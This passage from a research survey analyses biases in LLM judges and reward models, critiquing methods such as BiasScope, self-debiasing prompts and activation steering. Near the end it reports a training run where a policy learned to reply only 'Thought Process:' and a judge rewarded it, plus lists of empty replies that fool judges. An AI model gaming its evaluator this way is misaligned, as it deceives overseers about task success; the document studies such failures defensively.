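4. The teacher reads the question, both answers and the explanations. It decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake and, if so, names and defines the bias.
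5. The teacher compares the new biases with each other and with the list, and merges any that are too similar.
6. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second data set, JudgeBench, to fit each remaining candidate. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the candidate joins the list.

JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Each pair has one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one, so the error rate doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The search stops when a round adds no new biases to the list, or after four rounds.

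| Judge | Validated biases | Error on original pairs | Average error with a bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The error rate rose by an average of 6.9 points across the seven judges. This average had to be positive because it includes only candidates that had already raised the error rate on the same data.

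Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges had fewer validated biases. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger judges are more stable. But stronger judges also make fewer mistakes, so the teacher has fewer to analyze.

### What is on the list

Some of the biases that BiasScope added to its list matter. One is a preference for well-formatted text, which the search found in Qwen3-8B. This bias was already known by 2026, but it was not among the seven that BiasScope started with. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five other judges for a similar preference by giving them the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Four of the five strongly favoured markdown, choosing it 40 to 76 percentage points more often than plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on average.

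The count of 14 for Qwen3-8B overstates how many separate biases the search found. It includes length, which was on the starting list, and both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", which have nearly the same definition. The five candidates that raised the error rate most were elaboration, educational, accuracy, educational value and explanation bias, and all five amount to a preference for more detail ("accuracy bias" means favouring answers that look more precise).

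Other entries are ordinary mistakes with a psychological name. "Numerical bias" is a tendency to make calculation errors. "Algorithm misidentification bias" comes from a case where the judge mistook one method of finding prime numbers for another. The teacher is asked whether a cognitive bias caused the flawed judgment, which probably encourages such labels.

Lai and colleagues also ran one round on three judges, starting instead from a list of five social stereotypes. The search found length bias again for all three. This is weak evidence that it can find a known bias by itself, because the teacher's instructions use length bias as their worked example. The definition in the results matches that example word for word, so the teacher may have copied it.

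### Why the counts level off

For Qwen3-8B, the four rounds added nine biases, then four, then one, then none. The curves for the other judges flattened too. Lai and colleagues conclude that the search gradually exhausts "the set of discoverable biases".

That is true only of the biases this search can discover. Every round uses the same question pairs, judge and teacher, and mainly changes which biases guide the rewriting. New candidates are also less likely to pass the merging step as the list grows, because they have more entries to resemble. The count would therefore flatten even if the judge had many other biases that the RewardBench questions never trigger or that the teacher would never name.

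Lai and colleagues showed this by running a single round on different-sized portions of RM-Bench, which has about 9,000 pairs, and counting the validated biases.

| Judge | 25% of data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 22 |

The number of biases found for Mistral grew more with the last quarter of the data than with the third quarter. Some of this growth may be noise, since more data produce more candidates and some will pass validation by luck. Still, the list for Qwen2.5-7B was incomplete at 75% of the data, even though the count had just stayed at 18.

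The number of validated biases also depends on the teacher model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search validated 29 biases with the usual teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. *STADS* (2018) applies their statistics to software testing, where the "species" are behaviours of a program. These methods can estimate how much of the total a search has found, but that total includes only what the search can detect. If a fishing net has holes five centimetres wide, the number of species in the catch will level off regardless of how many smaller species pass through the net.

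### A low bar for validation

A candidate passes if the judge's error rate rises at all. With 620 pairs and an error rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 620), or 2.0 percentage points. If rewriting changed some verdicts at random but had no effect on average, the candidate would still join the list about half the time.

Comparing two runs on the same questions can be more precise than this figure suggests, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. The precision then depends on how many verdicts change. If 60 of the 620 changed, the standard error of the difference would be √60 / 620, or about 1.2 points. Lai and colleagues don't report how many changed.

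Two of Qwen3-8B's validated biases had effects well within the noise. "Moral licensing" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a net change of two or three verdicts, and "stereotype bias" raised it to 37.5%. The error rate on the original pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% across rounds. The other 12 biases raised the error rate by 3.8 to 10.1 points, and chance is unlikely to explain most of those increases.

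Rewriting itself may explain more of them. Whatever the bias, the teacher's instructions call for "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness" in the new version. A wrong answer rewritten this way could fool a judge more often even if the named bias had no effect. Lai and colleagues did not include a control in which the teacher polishes an answer without adding a bias. Unrequested polishing caused the false effect in Reber and colleagues' typo experiment. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B also contains both "simplification bias" and "complexity bias", which seems telling. A judge could favour simple answers to some questions and complex answers to others, but a general benefit from rewriting would also put both biases on the list.

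The team used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether the teacher had accidentally corrected the wrong answers, by comparing the final results in each pair. The results matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, so accidental corrections affected about 2% of pairs. That is far too few to explain the average rise of 6.9 points, but more than enough to explain the rises for moral licensing and stereotype bias.

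### What truncation removes

Lai and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten answers won only because they were longer. They cut them to roughly the length of the originals and had two judges compare the pairs again. They ran this test on RewardBench because cutting a JudgeBench answer could remove its final result.

| Version of the worse answer | Llama: error | Llama: tokens | Mistral: error | Mistral: tokens |
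|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| The same, truncated | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Rewritten for length bias only | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| The same, truncated | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

Truncation removed 18.5 points of the 21.5-point rise in error rate for Llama, and 18.6 of the 20 points for Mistral. The error rate stayed above its original level, so length can't be the whole explanation, as Lai and colleagues emphasise, but the remaining effect is only 3.0 points for Llama and 1.4 for Mistral.

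However, truncation can also cut off an answer's conclusion or end it mid-sentence. When Soumik gave five judges 25 pairs of complete and truncated answers, they chose the complete one 88 to 100% of the time. In the BiasScope check, only the worse answer was truncated, which gave the judge a reason besides length to reject it. This would lower the error rate even if length did not affect the judge's choices, so the check may understate the other biases.

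The answers rewritten for length alone roughly show how large this effect is. After truncation, Mistral's error rate on them was 4.8 points below the original level. Compared with the error rate on these answers, the various biases raised it by 3.3 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. But this comparison probably overstates the increases, because the length-biased answers lost about half their text and the others less than a third. A cleaner test would use complete rewritten answers from the teacher at the original length.

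### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The teacher wrote ten biased versions of each wrong answer in JudgeBench, which gave 6,200 pairs. Another judge, Qwen3-32B, then judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The team kept the 1,341 pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong both times. Human annotators removed 163 in which the two answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178.

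| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise is 25.9 points, but an unknown part of it comes from selection. JudgeBench-Pro contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B judged incorrectly, and questions that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for others.

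For example, suppose a benchmark has 60 easy questions, which any judge gets wrong 10% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which any judge gets wrong 70% of the time. The overall error rate is 34%. Now keep only the questions that one judge got wrong, on average six easy ones and 28 hard ones. A second judge of equal ability would get about 20 of these 34 wrong. That is an error rate of 59%, 25 points higher than before, although nobody has altered any answers.

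One could separate the two effects by testing the judges on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs, but Lai and colleagues compare them with the whole of JudgeBench instead. The annotators' agreement was very high, but they mainly checked whether the two answers really differed in correctness, so it confirms that the judges were wrong without showing that a bias misled them.

JudgeBench-Pro is still useful as a collection of hard cases, and the results suggest that a search using a small model can produce answers that much larger models misjudge. The error rates don't measure how often bias causes these judges to fail in normal use.

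### Training on the discovered biases

Lai and colleagues also tried to improve two judges using the discovered biases. The teacher added these biases to the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, and the team trained the judges on the modified data with DPO. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

| Judge and measure | No extra training | Ordinary UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback with biases added |
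|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, overall | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B, safety | 13.6% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overall | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 13.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

Training on the biased data worked much better than training on the ordinary data, mainly because the ordinary data made both judges worse. Compared with no training, the biased data raised scores by about one point and increased errors on safety questions. RewardBench is also where the search had found the biases, so these results don't show that the gains carry over to new questions. They also don't show that the new biases caused the gains, because the team didn't train another pair of judges on data rewritten with only the original seven biases.

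### Biases that explanations leave out

BiasScope relies on the judge's account of its own mistakes. The further explanations in step 3 increased the number of validated biases from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43 to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But a model can be influenced by something that never appears in its reasoning.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such influences in seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other despite the same ratio, without citing religion either time. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the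 cases where the decision changed.

Their search does not use the model's explanations to find candidates. A language model reads a few of the applications, 30 per task, and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. Another step creates two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less. The search reports a bias if both of these conditions hold:

- The attribute changes decisions more often in one direction than in the other. The team tests this with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the decision changed, and corrects for the number of attributes tested.
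- The model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of those cases.

The search found the gender and race effects that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and some they had not looked for, including preferences for Spanish speakers, proficient English and formal writing. Most effects were 2 to 6 percentage points. In a test with planted biases, the search detected 34 of the 40 that the model had been told to hide.

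Those decisions were about applicants, but AI judges that grade answers also leave influences out of their explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers or stories with invented labels. When one story was labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, swapping the labels changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Explanations can also mention labels that have little effect. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

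BiasScope's validation step can remove false leads of the second kind, but it can't find an influence that nobody proposed. The teacher sees both answers as well as the judge's explanations, so it may spot some features that the explanations omit. It is less likely to spot the influence of author labels, because the search changes the answers themselves. After the round that began with social stereotypes, Lai and colleagues concluded that judges are largely unaffected by social biases. Marioriyad and colleagues also found little effect from gender or ethnicity. But labelling authors as educated or uneducated changed Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points, and education appeared in just 13% of its explanations.

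Arcuschin and colleagues avoid the dependence on explanations, but their search is still limited to attributes that a language model generates. They consider this limit unavoidable when a model produces the hypotheses, and suggest adding ideas from human experts.

### Warning a judge about a known bias

Lists of known biases have an advantage over discovery searches because a named bias can be easy to correct. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two methods that need no training. In *bias-aware prompting*, the instructions describe a bias and warn the judge against it. In *self-debiasing*, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for a bias, and decides again.

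They tried both self-debiasing and the warning on three judges and seven biases, with 500 questions for each bias. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations. The warning improved them in 13, made no difference in one and made them slightly worse in seven, by at most 1.8 points.

The table gives Claude Opus 4.6's results. The position figure is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The other figures are accuracy rates.

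| Bias | Standard prompt | Warned of the bias | Self-debiasing, told the bias | Self-debiasing, given all seven | Self-debiasing, no bias named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 80.8% |
| Sentiment | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Position | 87.4% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Verbosity | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Bandwagon | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
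| Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Confidence | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

Authority bias, a preference for answers with invented citations, was the largest problem and responded best to a warning. Of the 106 questions that Claude had got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing only 28. On review, the judge often identified a citation as false but still labelled its verdict unbiased, because the answer seemed more relevant to the question.

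Trained fixes were less flexible than self-debiasing. Yin and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the three biases it wasn't trained on, it made the judge worse in five of nine combinations, while self-debiasing helped in all nine. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trains judges against a fixed list of biases and reports improvements on several common ones, but describes the problem as far from solved.

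Yin and colleagues built their own tests for authority, confidence and formatting. In these tests, the wrong answer always has the attractive feature and the correct answer always lacks it, so the tests can't detect overcorrection. A judge that had learned to penalize every citation would get a perfect score on the authority test, then reject well-sourced answers in normal use. Fixes for length bias appear to have overcorrected in this way. The team points out that self-debiasing did not turn correct authority verdicts into wrong ones, but on this test penalizing citations more heavily could only help. A fair test would also include correct answers with genuine citations.

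The last two columns of the table suggest that a judge may need a list for only some biases. A general request to look for any systematic bias worked as well as naming the right one for position and sentiment. For verbosity, the general request gained 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 when the judge had all seven definitions and 4.6 when it knew which one applied. For authority, the gains were 2.0, 5.6 and 5.6 points, in the same order. All seven biases are well known, so Claude's training data probably described them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a general request would help with a bias that nobody has described.

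## Reading an evaluator's preferences from data and activations

Wang and colleagues' search and BiasScope can test only the biases that a language model proposes. Other methods start from an evaluator's scores, training data or activations. Some use a language model only to describe a pattern they have already found, so they might find preferences that nobody would have thought to propose.

### Every possible one-token answer

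One search is exhaustive, but only for single-token answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten public reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models each scored about 256,000 tokens and the Llama 3-based models about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code.

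The ten included the two reward models mentioned earlier that preferred "Love" and "Freedom". The Gemma-based one gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both models also scored words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear mainly in unsafe, rejected answers in the training data, but they could not check this.

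The human comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of people, things and ideas. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling.

Reward models also tended to score common words higher. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect was still significant in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". They think it may come from the base models, which learn to assign higher probabilities to common words. In their later work on inherited values, Christian and colleagues found the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" in the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama models that had had no reward-model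 training, which supports the idea that base models leave traces of this kind.

Enumerating every possible reply soon becomes impractical as replies get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000² = 10 billion possible two-token replies to a single prompt. At 10,000 scores per second, scoring them all would take about 12 days. Three-token replies would take about 3,200 years, and there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens.

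Single-token scores also poorly predict the scores of longer replies. For the small Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.6, but a reply consisting of a markdown bold marker, "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4. Christian and colleagues found this reply with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps one token for another, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. The algorithm can search for much longer replies, but it may miss the best ones, and many of the replies it finds are ungrammatical strings that a policy would be unlikely to write.

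The method needs no preference data, and its scores are direct measurements. The explanations are less certain, because a word's frequency is only correlated with its score.

### Describing preference data with a sparse autoencoder

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyse the preference data instead of a reward model. Their main tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a long list of numbers from a few active features. The method has four steps:

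1. An embedding model turns each of the two answers in a pair into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other.
2. The autoencoder learns 32 features for the data set and has to rebuild each difference from about four of them. With so few available, a feature tends to settle on a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as the use of emojis in one answer but not the other.
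3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's values.
4. A regression estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices when length is held constant:

P(A chosen) = σ(constant + β × feature + γ × difference in length).

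The language model therefore names the features but does not choose them. The first three steps don't use the annotators' choices. They show which preferences a data set can measure, since annotators' choices can't reveal what they think of a feature that never differs between the two answers. Annotators for two of the seven data sets received the same instructions, but the data sets measured different preferences. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed in whether they engaged with a sensitive question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in content.

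The table shows some preferences that annotators expressed. LMArena here means votes from the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is an early collection of preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
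| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The sustainability result shows how reasonable choices can produce an evaluator bias. In the examples that Movva and colleagues read, sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF could likewise learn to penalize hedging, as the models that Fein and colleagues tested do.

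The features predicted annotators' choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions therefore miss roughly a third of the predictable signal, and any bias in that third remains unidentified. In Community Alignment, where some annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

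Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, so a feature may not have caused anyone's choice. They also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause, but for the reward model rather than the annotators. On LMArena, many of the refusals that voters rejected were correct refusals of toxic requests. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After the swaps it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas, which shows that the feature had identified pairs that were harming training. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward model.

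The method can find only differences that recur in the data and that the embeddings capture. The team left out maths and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to reflect whether an answer is correct. The method would also miss a bias that a reward model inherits from its base model.

Finding a bias of that kind requires looking inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each feature. One feature responds to calculations and programming, another to privacy and respect. The method then sorts features by whether they are associated with answers that people prefer. This sorting can't separate quality from a bias that people share, because it also counts a feature as positive when people prefer it for a bad reason.

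### Cues written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns from examples shown without their labels. The model must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program then runs every line on the whole data set, looks for patterns that are more common under one label, and checks them again on examples it had set aside.

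The method measures a pattern's strength by its odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava developed it on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" and "never" appeared in the second sentence of 32% of contradictions and, by calculation, about 14% of the other pairs. The odds of a negation word are 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 for contradictions and 0.14/0.86 = 0.16 for the other pairs, so the odds ratio is about 2.9.

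They also applied UNMASK to each of the six parts of RewardBench 2. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, the strongest patterns were mostly length and formatting, which were associated with rejected answers. Markdown headers stood out in the factual questions, and a teacherly opening stood out in the maths questions. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and all of them had the same label.

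Ravuru and Srivastava present this as recovering known biases without being told to look for them. That is slightly overstated for length, because their instructions to the language model give text length as an example of a structural pattern. The refusal result is also hard to call a bias, because refusing is often the right response in a safety test and an apology may be part of a good answer. Their experiment on film reviews has the same ambiguity. Words like "excellent" strongly predicted a positive review, but only because the label records the reviewer's opinion.

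The evidence from RewardBench 2 is correlational and describes only the benchmark, since no reward model was tested. Ravuru and Srivastava test for causation by having a language model remove a pattern without changing the correct label, then checking whether a classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the test for both models, although with only 27 edited examples the test could easily have missed an effect. A strong cue in the data is therefore a reason to test an evaluator, but it doesn't show that the evaluator uses the cue.

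Code is good at detecting word counts, list items and particular phrases, but much less suited to detecting sycophancy or invented evidence, which depend on meaning. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether models follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. There may have been no cues, or only cues that code could not express.

### Six mechanisms and a retrained reward model

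RewardExplainer produces explanations from pairs of answers and a reward model's scores. It was first trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, then trained with DPO to favour explanations that had passed both the addition test and the removal test. This second stage increased the share of explanations that passed both tests by 5 to 16 percentage points, depending on the models.

The six suspect features from the 50 pairs were assertive wording, precise uncertainty, padding, polished language, repetition of details from the user's question, and mention of related uses nobody had asked about. Some of these are less of a discovery than they look, because the explainer's training data included Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, which cover length and jargon. Fifty pairs is also a small sample. A feature that distinguishes the answers in 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of doing so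 in none of the 50.

He et al. then retrained three reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the features added. The table compares these models with ones trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
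|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
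| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

The targeted data helped most clearly on JudgeBiasBench, where it beat the ordinary data by more than four points for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. On RewardHackBench, more than half of each gain also came from ordinary data.

General accuracy fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork, but JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so differences this small could be noise. Skywork also got slightly worse at resisting sycophantic answers, falling from 79.5% to 77.1%. The targeting probably didn't cause this drop, because the score fell further with ordinary data, to 76.2%. If it did, the drop could be an early sign of bias substitution, since sycophancy was not one of the six features.

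The two-way test gives better evidence of causation than a correlation in the data because it changes an answer and measures the new score. The rewrites may still change more than the named feature. In the published example of precise uncertainty, the rewrite adds a confidence level of "80–90%" that nothing in the question supports. Rejecting invented numbers would be good, but a reward model that learns to reject such answers may instead be learning to reject any statement of uncertainty.

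### Directions in a judge's activations

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for biases in the internal activations of AI judges. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made versions of each answer with a favourable or unfavourable cue. There were seven kinds of cue, all from earlier research: which model supposedly wrote the answer, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, and the author's social identity.

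Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable ones had little effect. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points. A note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point, so this judge's scores did not simply follow the reviewers' opinion.

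Xu and colleagues compared the judge's activations on an answer with and without the cue, using only pairs in which the score had moved at least two points the expected way. They calculated a direction for each kind of bias from the differences, much as Fein and colleagues had done for reward models. Adding the bias direction to the activations for a plain answer made the judge score it as if the cue were there. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

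This evidence is causal, because the scores changed when the researchers changed the activations. It shows that the direction is enough to produce or cancel a biased score. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the judge normally produces the bias this way, which would take further experiments to establish. They could intervene only on open models, so the evidence for judges such as GPT-4.1 is purely behavioural.

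A simple classifier that used the directions could also predict whether a judge would unfairly take off at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen in training. A language model that read only the text scored about 0.63. But the benchmarks had the same cues as the training data, with new questions. Each direction comes from pairs that someone built to contain a particular bias, so the method can't find a bias that nobody has named.

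A detector built from known biases might also respond to an unknown one, because the biases overlap inside the judge. When Xu and colleagues steered a judge on one bias with the direction for another, the effect was less than half as strong as with the correct direction but about three to four times as strong as with a random one. They could test this by fitting the detector to six biases and trying it on the seventh, but they don't report such a test.

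Another option is to flag any answer whose activations are unusual, which would need no list. Xu and colleagues' more complex classifier, which included a measure of this among its inputs, did better than the simple one on familiar benchmarks but worse on new ones, where its AUC fell to 0.75. An unfamiliar topic can also produce unusual activations, so this method might often flag answers that the judge evaluated fairly.

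## Empty answers that judges accepted, and adversarial testing of evaluators

Training sometimes exposes an evaluator's weakness before any researcher has looked for it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, stopped answering questions. The run used 30,000 questions with known answers. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each reply with the reference answer and returned yes or no, which became a reward of 1 or 0.

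During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the finished policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and most of its other replies were similar openings with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

### Ten empty replies

The judge agreed closely with humans on 500 normal answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But normal answers contain solutions, so this check did not test how the judge would treat a reply without one.

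Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty replies: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings, including "Solution" in four languages. They paired each reply with thousands of questions from five data sets, three of them in mathematics. Since none of these replies contains an answer, every acceptance is an error.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest rate for one reply on one data set |
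|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time and a single colon 24.4% of the time. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

Larger judges were not consistently better at rejecting empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined a low false acceptance rate with good accuracy, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the reply. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero, which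 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers match.

A more general remedy had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Retraining on truncated answers

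To repair the weakness, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a specialised judge. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. That sentence usually just restates the task, so they labelled it an incorrect answer. They made sure none of the ten test replies was in the new data, then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

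The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten replies 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% for any combination of reply and data set. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.90.

Training on truncated answers accounts for only part of the improvement. The earlier specialised judge, which had the same base model but no truncated answers in its training data, already averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. So ordinary training in grading and a different prompt had already removed most of the problem.

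The repair could also have biased the judge against short answers, because every truncated answer is short and wrong. The comparison with human verdicts would probably not reveal this, since its answers came from a model told to write out its reasoning. A better check would include correct answers that are only a number or a phrase.

A low acceptance rate on ten known replies is weak evidence of how a judge will handle unknown ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the repaired judge on a large set of replies from an automated search, and the judge accepted at least one of them on about 2 to 10% of questions, depending on the data set. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a less extreme form of the weakness in a newer reward model, which accepted 11.5% of replies that analyse a question but never give a final answer. These replies are harder to reject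 than a blank space because the correct answer may appear several times in the analysis.

### Training a second model to find failures

Zhao and colleagues found their failure by accident. *Adversarial training* looks for failures deliberately:

1. A second model learns, or receives guidance, to write answers that the evaluator scores too high.
2. Some check confirms that the answers are bad.
3. The confirmed failures join the training data as rejected answers, and the developers retrain the evaluator.
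4. The search starts again on the new evaluator.

The second step, deciding whether a high score is wrong, is the hardest. An empty reply is obviously wrong, but a long answer to an open-ended question might deserve its high score. An early proposal, from 2016, was to look for answers on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but this would require a lot of human labour.

Researchers can plant errors in step-by-step reasoning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses one model to make correct reasoning steps wrong and trains a reward model to detect the errors. For answers in general, researchers need another way to identify failures.

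### Two reward models that disagree

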